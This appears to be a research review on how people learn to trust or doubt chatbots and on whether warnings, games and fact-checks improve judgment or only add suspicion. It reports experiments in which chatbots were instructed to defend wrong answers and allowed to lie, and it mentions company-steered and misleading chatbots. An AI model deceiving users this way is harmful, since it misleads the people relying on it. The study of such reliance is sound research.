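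In the first experiment, everyone saw the same model predictions, and 80% of the first 20 were right. Some people read that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others read nothing about it. Before the feedback screen, those who had read 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variance in switching before the screen and 1.4% after it.

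In the third experiment, the model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates, depending on the participant, and then made the same predictions for everyone on the last 20. After a single screen of feedback, people who had seen higher accuracy switched to the model's answers more often, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

People also seem to have compared the model with themselves. In the first experiment, every group agreed with the model more often after the screen, even people who had been told to expect 95% accuracy and had just seen 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model, so most had good reason to rely on it more.

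Stated accuracy figures can have odd effects. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted a system more after reading that it was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers explained the percentage as a frequency. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who received information about an AI's accuracy estimated that accuracy better. For one type of recommendation, their average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 21 for people without the information. But both groups moved toward the AI's recommendations by about the same amount.

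Observed accuracy doesn't always affect trust ratings. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that whether a system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same had no significant effect on trust.

### Chatbots that are always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues ran this kind of test with conversations. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. One question asks whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the pool. (It falls.)

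Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, which established the chatbot's track record, a "helpful" chatbot defended the right answer every time, a "mixed" one twice and an "unhelpful" one never. Each chatbot agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation the chatbot always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

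Experiment 1 tested 123 psychology students, who learned the right answer after each conversation. On the last question, which they had been very unsure about, they followed the helpful chatbot 95% of the time, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. The researchers estimated that 40% would have switched by chance, so the unhelpful chatbot was still persuasive after being wrong four times in a row.

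*Experiment 2* repeated this with 128 students who never learned the right answers. They followed the three chatbots 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, so the chatbots' records made no difference.

In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, because the first two experiments had taken place at different times. To make the last question a harder test, they chose the one each student had been most confidently right about, so the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer. Half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that gave the chatbot's answer without reasons.

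| | Followed after four right answers | Followed after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students got feedback, they relied much more on a chatbot that had been right. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful chatbot slightly more often than the helpful one, but this difference could be due to chance.

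Conversations were more persuasive than hints, but a good record made people more likely to follow the chatbot in both cases. The gap in the table is larger for conversations (46 points) than for hints (19), but few people followed hints, which limited how large their gap could be. A good record multiplied the odds of following the chatbot by about 8 for conversations and 5 for hints, a difference that was not significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people learn from feedback how good a clue the chatbot's answer is, and that conversation makes the answer more persuasive without making people more sensitive to the record.

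#### Why people learned nothing without feedback

The helpful and unhelpful chatbots each agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice on questions where the participant was confident. Without the right answers, the two records looked much the same. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who know little about a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them. This experiment was designed so that participants couldn't use agreement to tell the two chatbots apart.

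People still judged the chatbots' arguments to some extent. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, students who received no feedback and initially disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. In Experiment 2, people rated the unhelpful chatbot as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed it just as readily as the helpful one in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

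### Chatbots and human advisers

In *Experiment 4*, 263 American adults took advice from either a chatbot (GPT-5) or another participant. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone got feedback. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. In the last conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, people followed the chatbot 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

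Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or a chatbot, so this result is not simply algorithm appreciation, although 94% of those with the chatbot guessed correctly. The researchers told the human advisers which answer to defend, and in 48% of conversations it was the opposite of their own. Even when defending a right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A perfect record may not help an adviser who says such things, and doctors or friends who chose their own position might do better.

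#### Reliance that starts high

In Experiment 4, people who disagreed with the chatbot adopted its answer 83% of the time when it had no track record. The rate was 90% after the chatbot gave four right answers, which was not a significant increase, but it fell to 55% after a mixed record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it when they learn of errors.

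A good record may still add a little trust. The 83% came from first conversations in which the chatbot mostly defended right answers, which are easier to defend. In a fairer comparison, using only first conversations from the mixed group, reliance rose from 74% to 90%, which was just statistically significant.

Reliance this high is compatible with the Reuters Institute's finding that only 20% of people trust news from chatbots. People may doubt a chatbot's news but accept its answers about physics, or they may say they distrust it and follow it anyway. In Experiment 1, students rated the unhelpful chatbot's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 but followed it 61% of the time.

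### The reliance slope

A single number can summarize how strongly reliance responds to reliability:

reliance slope = (share who follow the better adviser − share who follow the worse) ÷ (better adviser's accuracy − worse adviser's accuracy)

For the conversations in Experiment 3, the slope of reliance against the adviser's accuracy is (0.67 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0.46 with feedback and (0.38 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0) = −0.10 without it. If the relationship is a straight line, reliance rises by 4.6 points for each 10-percentage-point increase in accuracy when people get feedback. The margins of error are about ±0.17 and ±0.20, respectively, so the slope without feedback is compatible with no effect.

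The slope also gives a rough estimate of how many people's reliance depended on the chatbot's record. If nobody would follow only the unhelpful chatbot, then 21% of people with feedback would follow either one, 33% would follow neither, and 46% would follow only the one that had been right. But each person saw only one chatbot, so the researchers can't tell who belongs to which group.

| Experiment | Last question | Range of accuracy | Slope |
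|---|---|---|---|
| 1, feedback | Very unsure | 0 to 100% | 0.34 |
| 2, no feedback | Very unsure | 0 to 100% | 0.01 |
| 3, feedback | Very sure and right | 0 to 100% | 0.46 |
| 3, no feedback | Very sure and right | 0 to 100% | −0.10 |
| 4, chatbot, feedback | Very sure, right or wrong | 50 to 100% | 0.70 |
| 4, human, feedback | Very sure, right or wrong | 50 to 100% | 0.12 |

The adults in Experiment 4 used a different model from the students in Experiment 1, answered a different kind of last question and saw only the upper half of the accuracy range. In Experiment 1, the slope was also limited by how readily people followed any chatbot when they were unsure. The table therefore does not show that the adults were twice as sensitive to a chatbot's record as the students.

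#### The ideal slope

A slope of 1 isn't always ideal, because a person who already knows the answer should ignore both advisers. Suppose that a person's own answer has a probability *p* of being right and the adviser's has a probability *r*. If there are two possible answers, the errors are independent and the two disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

*r*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *r*)]

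Someone who began by considering every level of accuracy equally likely should expect an adviser to be right 5/6 of the time after four right answers, and 1/6 of the time after four wrong ones. To be right as often as possible, a person should switch to the adviser's answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

| Chance that the person's own answer is right | Chance that the adviser is right, after four right answers | Chance that the adviser is right, after four wrong answers | Ideal slope |
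|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 17% | 1 |
| 55% | 80% | 14% | 1 |
| 97.5% | 11% | 0.5% | 0 |

Students in Experiment 3 reported 95% confidence in their answer to the last question. On the researchers' scale, where 0 means having no idea, that corresponds to a 97.5% chance of being right, so students who took their confidence literally should have ignored both chatbots. But across the four experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Students who knew they were this overconfident should have used the second row and always followed the helpful chatbot, even though it would have misled them on this question. The slope of 0.46 lies between these two ideals, so it doesn't show whether people responded too much or too little.

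Experiment 1 is easier to judge. People were very unsure of their last answer, so the ideal slope was close to 1. Their actual slope fell far short of that because they often followed the unhelpful chatbot. Without feedback, anyone who couldn't judge the arguments would have no way to tell the chatbots apart, so their ideal slope would be near 0.

People may also respond to feedback less than they should. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as probability theory required. If the evidence should have lowered someone's estimate from 80% to 60%, they would typically have lowered it to about 70%.

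### When right answers come late or never

People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, as Jones and colleagues point out, so they often can't tell when the answer is wrong. A programmer may find out within seconds that a chatbot's code doesn't run. Someone who follows its advice on diet or savings may wait years to see the result, and a rejected job application may have nothing to do with the cover letter the chatbot wrote. Some questions about history, politics or relationships never get a definite answer.

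When results come late, people may blame the wrong advice. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. Each game's outcome depended on a series of decisions. Players changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, but often failed to identify which decisions or adviser had caused the problem. With only 26 players, the study can't show how common such mistakes are.

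People who notice only some errors will also overestimate the chatbot. Suppose that a chatbot has an accuracy of *a*, and that a user notices a share *v* of its errors and assumes that everything else was right. Then

perceived accuracy = 1 − *v*(1 − *a*)

If a user notices a quarter of a chatbot's errors, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time will seem right 95% of the time. If its accuracy falls to 60%, it will still seem right 90% of the time. The 20-point drop looks like a 5-point drop, so this user's trust would change little even if they responded perfectly to every error they saw.

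Checking answers helps people match their trust to a chatbot's reliability, but people who trust a chatbot have little reason to check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation, assumes that users learn the truth about an AI's answers only when they verify them, and otherwise get a noisier and more optimistic impression. People who refuse to use chatbots don't find out how accurate the chatbots are either, so a lack of feedback can preserve distrust as well as trust.

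Experiencing errors seems to have more effect than hearing about them. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites an experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only been told about them. Ryser and colleagues describe everyday use as a loop in which people act on an answer, see how it turns out and gradually learn when to trust the chatbot. People can learn this way only if they see the outcome. In Experiment 2, reliance did not change systematically over five conversations.

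Users can get some feedback by asking a chatbot questions they already know the answer to. But they need to be right about those answers, and confidence is a poor guide to whether they are. The participants without feedback were confident in their answers to the first four questions, but half of those answers were wrong.

### How far the results apply

#### Few conversations and extreme advisers

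Having only four conversations matters less when one chatbot is always right and the other always wrong. Real users more often need to tell a chatbot that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. The first has a 41% chance of getting four questions in a row right and the second 66%, so a perfect record over four questions is weak evidence of which is which. Users would need to check roughly 100 answers from each before the expected difference exceeded the margin of error.

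Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave people more practice. They had 200 adults judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly said which color of dots was more numerous, with feedback after every judgment. There were equal numbers of each color, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. In the standard condition, correct judgments rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. People went from accepting 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones to accepting 90% and 18%, so d′ increased from about 0.6 to 2.2.

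People also learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident. They had more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of the people in that condition never learned to judge it well. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people expected ChatGPT to struggle with the math problems that humans find hard. They still believed this after many examples, even though its performance was unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans.

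#### Students with little to lose

Learning from feedback doesn't seem to be limited to students, since the adults in Experiment 4 had an average age of 37 and Li and Steyvers' participants averaged 43. But the finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from students at one American university, because Experiment 4 gave everyone feedback.

Jones and colleagues also didn't pay people for right answers, and people with more at stake might scrutinize the arguments more closely. Yin and colleagues found that a bonus of 10 cents per correct prediction had no effect, but 10 cents is much less than someone risks by acting on bad medical advice.

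#### Chatbots with orders to persuade

The experiments may overstate how persuasive an ordinary chatbot is when it makes a mistake. The chatbots in the study were told to defend wrong answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot may back down when a user objects. When people disagreed with a chatbot, it persuaded them 71% of the time if it held its position, but only 8% of the time if it backed down. The chatbots backed down in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer. GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations, so newer models may follow such instructions more consistently.

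The results apply more directly to a chatbot that a company has instructed to steer customers toward its products. Participants in Experiment 1 could tell that the unhelpful chatbot was often wrong, but they thought it was about equally likely that it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

#### Hard questions

The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. On easier questions, people could catch more errors themselves, which would give them some of the feedback the experiment withheld.

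Errors on easy questions may also reduce trust more. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people judged a system to be less accurate when it failed at easy tasks than when it failed at hard ones. The same number of errors might therefore have lowered reliance more if the questions had been easier.

But many people consult a chatbot because they find a question hard. Among people who were 90% confident, chatbots in the four experiments were about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade them when defending a right answer than a wrong one. Among people who were 50% confident, the difference was only about 1 point.

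## Whether warnings and other aids improve judgment or only add doubt

People who never learn the right answers can still get other kinds of help. Many chatbots display a reminder that they can make mistakes, social networks publish tips for spotting fake news, and some AI systems explain their answers or link to sources. Like the labels on headlines, these aids may help people tell right answers from wrong ones or only make them more suspicious of everything. Researchers must test them on both right and wrong answers, because people would reject more wrong answers in either case.

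*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that doubting the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood. Someone who rejects the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may go unvaccinated, whereas the harm from believing that 5G towers cause the disease was mostly damage to towers.

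### Games about misinformation

Much of the evidence comes from two free browser games, Bad News and Go Viral!. In Bad News, players spread misinformation and gain followers with techniques such as emotional language, conspiracy theories and fake accounts. Psychologists call this inoculation because they hope a small dose of misinformation will help people resist it later. In the early studies, people rated news posts before and after playing. They rated false posts lower afterwards, so the researchers concluded that the games worked.

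Average ratings can mislead even when a study includes true posts. Suppose people believe 99.4% of the true posts, because the stories are famous, and 50% of the false ones. If people only become stricter, those figures might fall to 97.7% and 31%. The gap grows from about 49 to 67 points, although d′ stays at 2.5. Something similar may have happened in the first study of Bad News, which had about 14,000 players. Before playing, people rated the study's true headlines near the top of the scale, and the researchers had made up the false ones.

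Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed five studies of the two games, using the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well players told true from false and a separate score to measure bias. In one study of Go Viral!, 1,771 players rated three true and three false posts. Their AUC rose negligibly, from 0.89 to 0.90, while their tendency to call posts false rose by 0.27 standard deviations. In a second study, the players again became more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false, and a control group that played Tetris did not change on either measure. A week later, both groups were better at telling true from false. Tetris is unlikely to teach this, so the posts in the last test were probably easier.

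The reanalysis then pooled the results of all five studies. The table gives the average change from before to after, in standard deviations.

| | Played Bad News or Go Viral! | Played Tetris or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Tendency to call news false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

The games clearly made people more suspicious. The evidence that they did not improve discrimination is weaker. The difference in discrimination was 0.08, with a margin of error of about 0.30 (calculated from the published test statistic), so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

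#### The reply and the replications

Researchers who had developed the inoculation approach responded with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and short videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. The larger sample could explain why they detected an improvement that the earlier analysis missed, but it does not explain why they found no added suspicion.

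Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the research group ran all 33 experiments itself, so they may share a flaw. For example, if the false posts used in the experiments had unusually obvious signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news.

Independent tests have been less favorable. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications by teams of psychology students, who used more true tweets than the original study. Playing the game lowered belief in false tweets in all four, and lowered belief in true tweets about as much.

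*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) followed up the most encouraging result, an improvement in discrimination of 0.45 standard deviations among 1,002 Indian adults. Everyone in that study rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. Their sample was large enough to detect an improvement of about 0.3 but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

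*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that the added suspicion may partly result from study design, such as including more false items than true ones. The Indian studies had three false headlines for every true one, and people who notice such a ratio have good reason to become stricter. But the two Go Viral! studies had equal numbers of true and false posts, and their players still became more suspicious.

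Feedback may limit the added suspicion. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment by Leder and colleagues with 2,558 people, some of whom played the game Bad News and also did feedback exercises. Those who only played became more suspicious by 0.35 standard deviations, with no significant change in discrimination. Those who also did the exercises became more suspicious by 0.16, and their discrimination improved by 0.06. The gain is tiny, but it fits the evidence from chatbot experiments that people learn whom to trust when they find out what was right.

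### Fact-checks, tips and news coverage

Unlike games, which reach only people who choose to play them, fact-checks and news stories about misinformation can reach anyone. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested these more common aids on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, then rated the accuracy of three true and two false claims on a four-point scale. The posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, each in a standard version and one designed to cause less general doubt. A control group saw none of these.

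In the United States, the ratings fell by the following amounts compared with the control group:

| What people saw | Fall for false claims | Fall for true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | 0.37 | not significant |
| Tips for spotting fake news | 0.14 | not significant |
| Tips for spotting biased news | not significant | 0.10 |
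| News coverage of misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| The same coverage, adding that misinformation is rare | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The effect of ordinary news coverage was close to a pure change in acceptance bias, since people lowered their ratings of true and false claims almost equally. Only the two kinds of fact-check significantly widened the gap between those ratings. In Poland, none of the aids widened the gap, and ordinary news coverage narrowed it. In Hong Kong, none of the aids had a significant effect. The redesigned versions did no better than the standard ones in almost every comparison, though more than a third of participants failed a check of whether they had noticed what their version stressed.

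An aid can improve discrimination and still make a person's beliefs less accurate overall. The fact-check in the first row lowered belief in each false claim by 0.35 points and in each true claim by 0.11. Someone who sees more than about 3.3 true claims for every false one would therefore lose more belief in true claims, in total, than in false ones. Hoes and colleagues think that the average person meets far more reliable news than misinformation. In this case the harm would have been brief, because all the effects in the United States, including the useful ones, had disappeared a week later.

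### People already lean toward doubt

Whether more suspicion helps depends on how suspicious people already are. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged real-world news items without any aid. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news (*d* = 1.12). They also made larger errors about true news than about false news (*d* = 0.32), so on average they leaned toward doubt.

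Pfänder and Altay show why a lean toward doubt or belief matters with two imaginary groups that tell true news from false equally well. The first believes 50% of true news and 20% of false news, so it errs mostly by doubting true news. The second believes 80% of true news and 50% of false news, so it errs mostly by believing false news. A warning that lowered belief in everything might help the second group and would probably harm the first.

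Political opinions had this kind of effect. People were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones whether or not the headlines suited their politics, but they were much more skeptical of those that did not (a difference of 0.78).

The tendency toward doubt may depend on how researchers choose the news items. Most studies took their false items from fact-checking websites. In three American studies that automatically collected recent headlines from news outlets, people were worse at telling true from false and tended toward belief. Stronger suspicion might therefore help with some kinds of news and hurt with others, and an aid that adds the same doubt to every item can't adjust for this difference.

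### Warnings on AI answers

A person may read a warning under a chatbot answer, agree with it and still do nothing. Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish between recognizing that an answer may be wrong (skepticism), checking it against another source (verification) and letting it affect a decision (reliance). They also separate trying to check an answer from succeeding, since someone may look for an error and miss it.

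Few experiments follow people through all these steps. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies, all of which examined reliance, while six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. If people rely less on an AI system after a warning, researchers usually can't tell whether those people checked its answers or dismissed them without checking.

The simplest test of such a warning is a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues. Medical students used ChatGPT to help make diagnoses, with or without the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". According to Blanchard and colleagues, the notice made no significant difference to how much the students followed its advice. One possible reason is that the students already knew that chatbots make mistakes.

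A more forceful warning can change attitudes without changing what people believe about a particular text. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before people read a misleading AI-generated text. Blanchard and colleagues report that people came to trust AI less in general, so the warning would have looked effective in a survey about trust in AI, but the misinformation influenced their reasoning about as much as before.

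Warnings may still be useful in combination with evidence. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) describes an experiment in which a warning about AI errors did too little on its own to protect people from a misleading text, but the warning and a later correction together eliminated the text's influence. The warning may have made people more open to evidence, as a skeptic would be, or it may have just given them another reason to reject the text. To find out which, researchers could show some people a second source that confirms a true AI-generated text. Skeptics should then believe the text more, while people who have merely turned against AI should not.

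A disclaimer may increase some people's trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short texts about finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer in various positions or none. One participant wrote that the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. Todkar concludes that disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust in the texts about AI, partly because the average rating, 3.84 out of 5, was above the middle of the scale. But trust could have fallen to that level from a higher one. The question about the disclaimer's influence also worked badly, since people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence 3.12 out of 5 on average. The study did not compare accurate texts with inaccurate ones, so it can't show whether disclaimers improved anyone's judgment.

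### An instruction to stay skeptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested the effect of directly telling people to be careful. In four experiments at Paderborn University and online, 131 people sorted images into two categories. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others separated real photographs from AI-generated fakes. Everyone did the task alone first, then again at least a day later with advice from a supposed AI system. The researchers made up the advice, which was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, and finally 90% again.

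Before the second session, half the participants read that the AI was very good at the task and that they should use its advice, although it could make some errors. The other half read much the same information, but with more emphasis on errors. The researchers encouraged this group to trust their intuition, stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Here d′ measures how well people sorted the images, so an increase shows that the advice helped. It rose by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the cautious group, and the margins of error overlap. Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but in their discussion they describe the result as no change with a slight tendency to get worse. The cautious group benefited slightly less from correct advice (by 0.13), and wrong advice hurt both groups about equally.

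The simpler counts show even less effect. When the AI contradicted participants' first-session answers, both groups switched to its answer 74% of the time if it was right. If it was wrong, the cautious group switched 34% of the time and the neutral group 35%. If switches to right advice count as hits and switches to wrong advice as false alarms, both groups have a discrimination score (d′) of about 1.05 and an acceptance bias (c) of about −0.1, so the instruction seems to have changed neither by much. The neutral group had also read that errors could occur, so the experiment compared a strong reminder with a weak one.

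The study also tested whether people noticed when the advice got worse. The abstract says that trust rose and distrust fell after the AI's quality declined, but the results section and conclusion say the opposite. The signs of the published coefficients match the abstract under the coding given in the paper. Without a correction, the study is not sound evidence for either direction. The performance results are clearer. Performance dropped while the advice was bad and returned to its earlier level when the advice improved, so the bad phase did not discourage people from using good advice later.

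Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction only once, at the start. A disclaimer that stays on the screen may have more effect, and other researchers have tested one.

### Explanations, sources and highlighting

Bo and colleagues tested three aids on 400 people who answered questions from a law school admission test or estimated numbers from images. One was a disclaimer that stayed visible. Another highlighted the words for which the AI's uncertainty was high. In the third, the AI's advice implied an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out. Blanchard and colleagues report that each aid reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but that the aids generally didn't make people rely on the AI more appropriately. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on it.

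Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how features of an AI's answers affect people's reliance on them. As Blanchard and colleagues describe the results, adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, think the answers were better, and ask fewer follow-up questions. Links to sources and inconsistencies within an explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers.

Sources probably help more than explanations because they let readers compare the answer with something else. An explanation comes from the same system as the answer and can be just as wrong, while making the answer seem complete. Inconsistencies help for a similar reason, because readers can see that two contradictory statements can't both be true even if they don't know the subject.

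However, links can also raise trust without improving judgment. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or invented, and usually lost that trust once they checked them. To test whether people use the links, researchers could show some people an answer with sources that support it and others the same answer with sources that contradict it. If both groups trust the answer equally, they have not read the sources.

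### Telling people where an AI system fails

A warning about a particular weakness gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others, while a general warning applies equally to every answer. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about geography but only 30 of 100 requests for citations. Without a warning, a user who can't judge the individual answers accepts 80% of each kind. After a general warning, the user accepts 60% of each. After a warning that the chatbot often invents citations, the user still accepts 80% of the geography answers but only 40% of the citations.

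| | Right answers accepted (of 120) | Wrong answers accepted (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 96 | 64 | 112 |
| General warning | 72 | 48 | 104 |
| Warning about citations | 84 | 36 | 128 |

Each warning reduces the number of accepted answers from 160 to 120. The general warning leaves d′ at 0 and makes the user's decisions worse, because most of the chatbot's answers are right. The specific warning raises d′ to about 0.65, although the user is no better at judging any single citation.

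There is some evidence that telling people where an AI system tends to fail helps them judge its advice. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave users short descriptions of such failures in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues report that users caught more errors and relied on the system more appropriately. Wording that matches a model's own confidence also helped people in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Like the descriptions, it has the advantage of differing from one answer to the next.

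Such descriptions need someone to find the model's weaknesses first and update the list whenever the company changes the model. An outdated warning about citations would make people reject good ones. It is also unclear whether people scrutinize some topics more than others without help. Many say they are more careful about health, but Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared a risky topic with a safer one in the same experiment.

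### Giving people a way to check

In most of these experiments, people judge an answer only from what is on the screen. A skeptic and a cynic may then behave identically, because the skeptic cannot look for more evidence. In the study by Hoes and colleagues, American participants rated some true claims lower after seeing news coverage of misinformation. Some may have wanted to look the claims up first, and others may have stopped believing the news. Hoes and colleagues call the change increased skepticism, but both groups would score the same on their measure.

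An experiment can separate the two by letting people check. The table shows how three invented people might treat true answers from a chatbot.

| | Accepts when checking is impossible | Checks when it is possible | Accepts after a reliable source confirms the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 30% | 80% | 95% |
| Cynic | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| Automatic believer | 95% | 5% | 98% |

An ordinary experiment records only the first column, where the skeptic and the cynic look the same. The second column is better but still ambiguous, because a person may skip checking out of laziness or lack of time. The third column comes closest to the definition of cynicism as distrust that evidence does not change. To fill it in fairly, researchers would have to show the source to people chosen at random, because they would learn almost nothing about the cynics if they looked only at people who had chosen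 to check.

They would also need false answers, each paired with a source that contradicts it. Otherwise, someone who believes whatever they read last would look like a skeptic.

Researchers can also observe people working instead of asking them, since people exaggerate how often they click on links. Liu and colleagues (2026), whose study Blanchard and colleagues summarize, recorded 77 people using a chatbot to answer a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in its replies. People who relied too much on the chatbot often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task carefully. Some hesitated over an error and then accepted it anyway. They already had some doubt but did not act on it, so a warning that only made them doubt more might not have helped.

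### The cost of checking

People often have good reason not to check, because it takes time. Suppose that checking always reveals the truth and costs *v* units, where rejecting a right answer again does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one *k* units. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, checking is the best choice when *v* is less than the expected harm of accepting, (1 − *p*)*k*, and also less than that of rejecting, *p*. This means when

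*v* < *p* < 1 − *v* ÷ *k*

Below this range the person should reject the answer without checking, and above it they should accept it without checking. The table shows the range when *k* = 4.

| Cost of checking | Reject if *p* is below | Check if *p* is between | Accept if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% and 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% and 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.8 or more | 80% | never | 80% |

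When checking takes enough effort, even a perfect skeptic never checks, and rejects every answer that is less than 80% likely to be right. An observer would see only dismissal, so researchers who want to identify cynics have to make checking easy and see who still refuses.

The effect of a warning also depends on how much effort checking takes. Suppose a warning lowers one user's confidence in an answer from 98% to 90%. If the effort of checking is 0.1, the user goes from accepting the answer to checking it, as intended. If the effort is 0.5, the user still accepts it. If a warning lowers another user's confidence from 60% to 45% and the effort is 0.5, that user goes from checking the answer to rejecting it unchecked. An experiment could test this by giving some people a warning, some a link to the relevant passage to make checking easier, some both and some neither. If the reasoning is right,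 the warning should increase checking mainly among people who have the link.

Surveys suggest that many people don't check AI output even when checking could matter. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and another survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. Neither figure shows how many people should have checked, since some requests, such as ten ideas for a party, produce nothing to verify.

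Lawyers can verify the court cases they cite, and looking up a case takes little effort compared with the harm of citing one that doesn't exist. Yet by May 2026 a public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations, according to Blanchard and colleagues. The database can't show how often lawyers check, because it doesn't count the filings in which they caught the errors. Courts have punished lawyers for failing to verify invented citations and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse.

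Customers can have a harder time than lawyers, because they may not know there is anything to check. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The correct information was elsewhere on the same website, but a customer would have had to doubt the chatbot's answer before looking for it.
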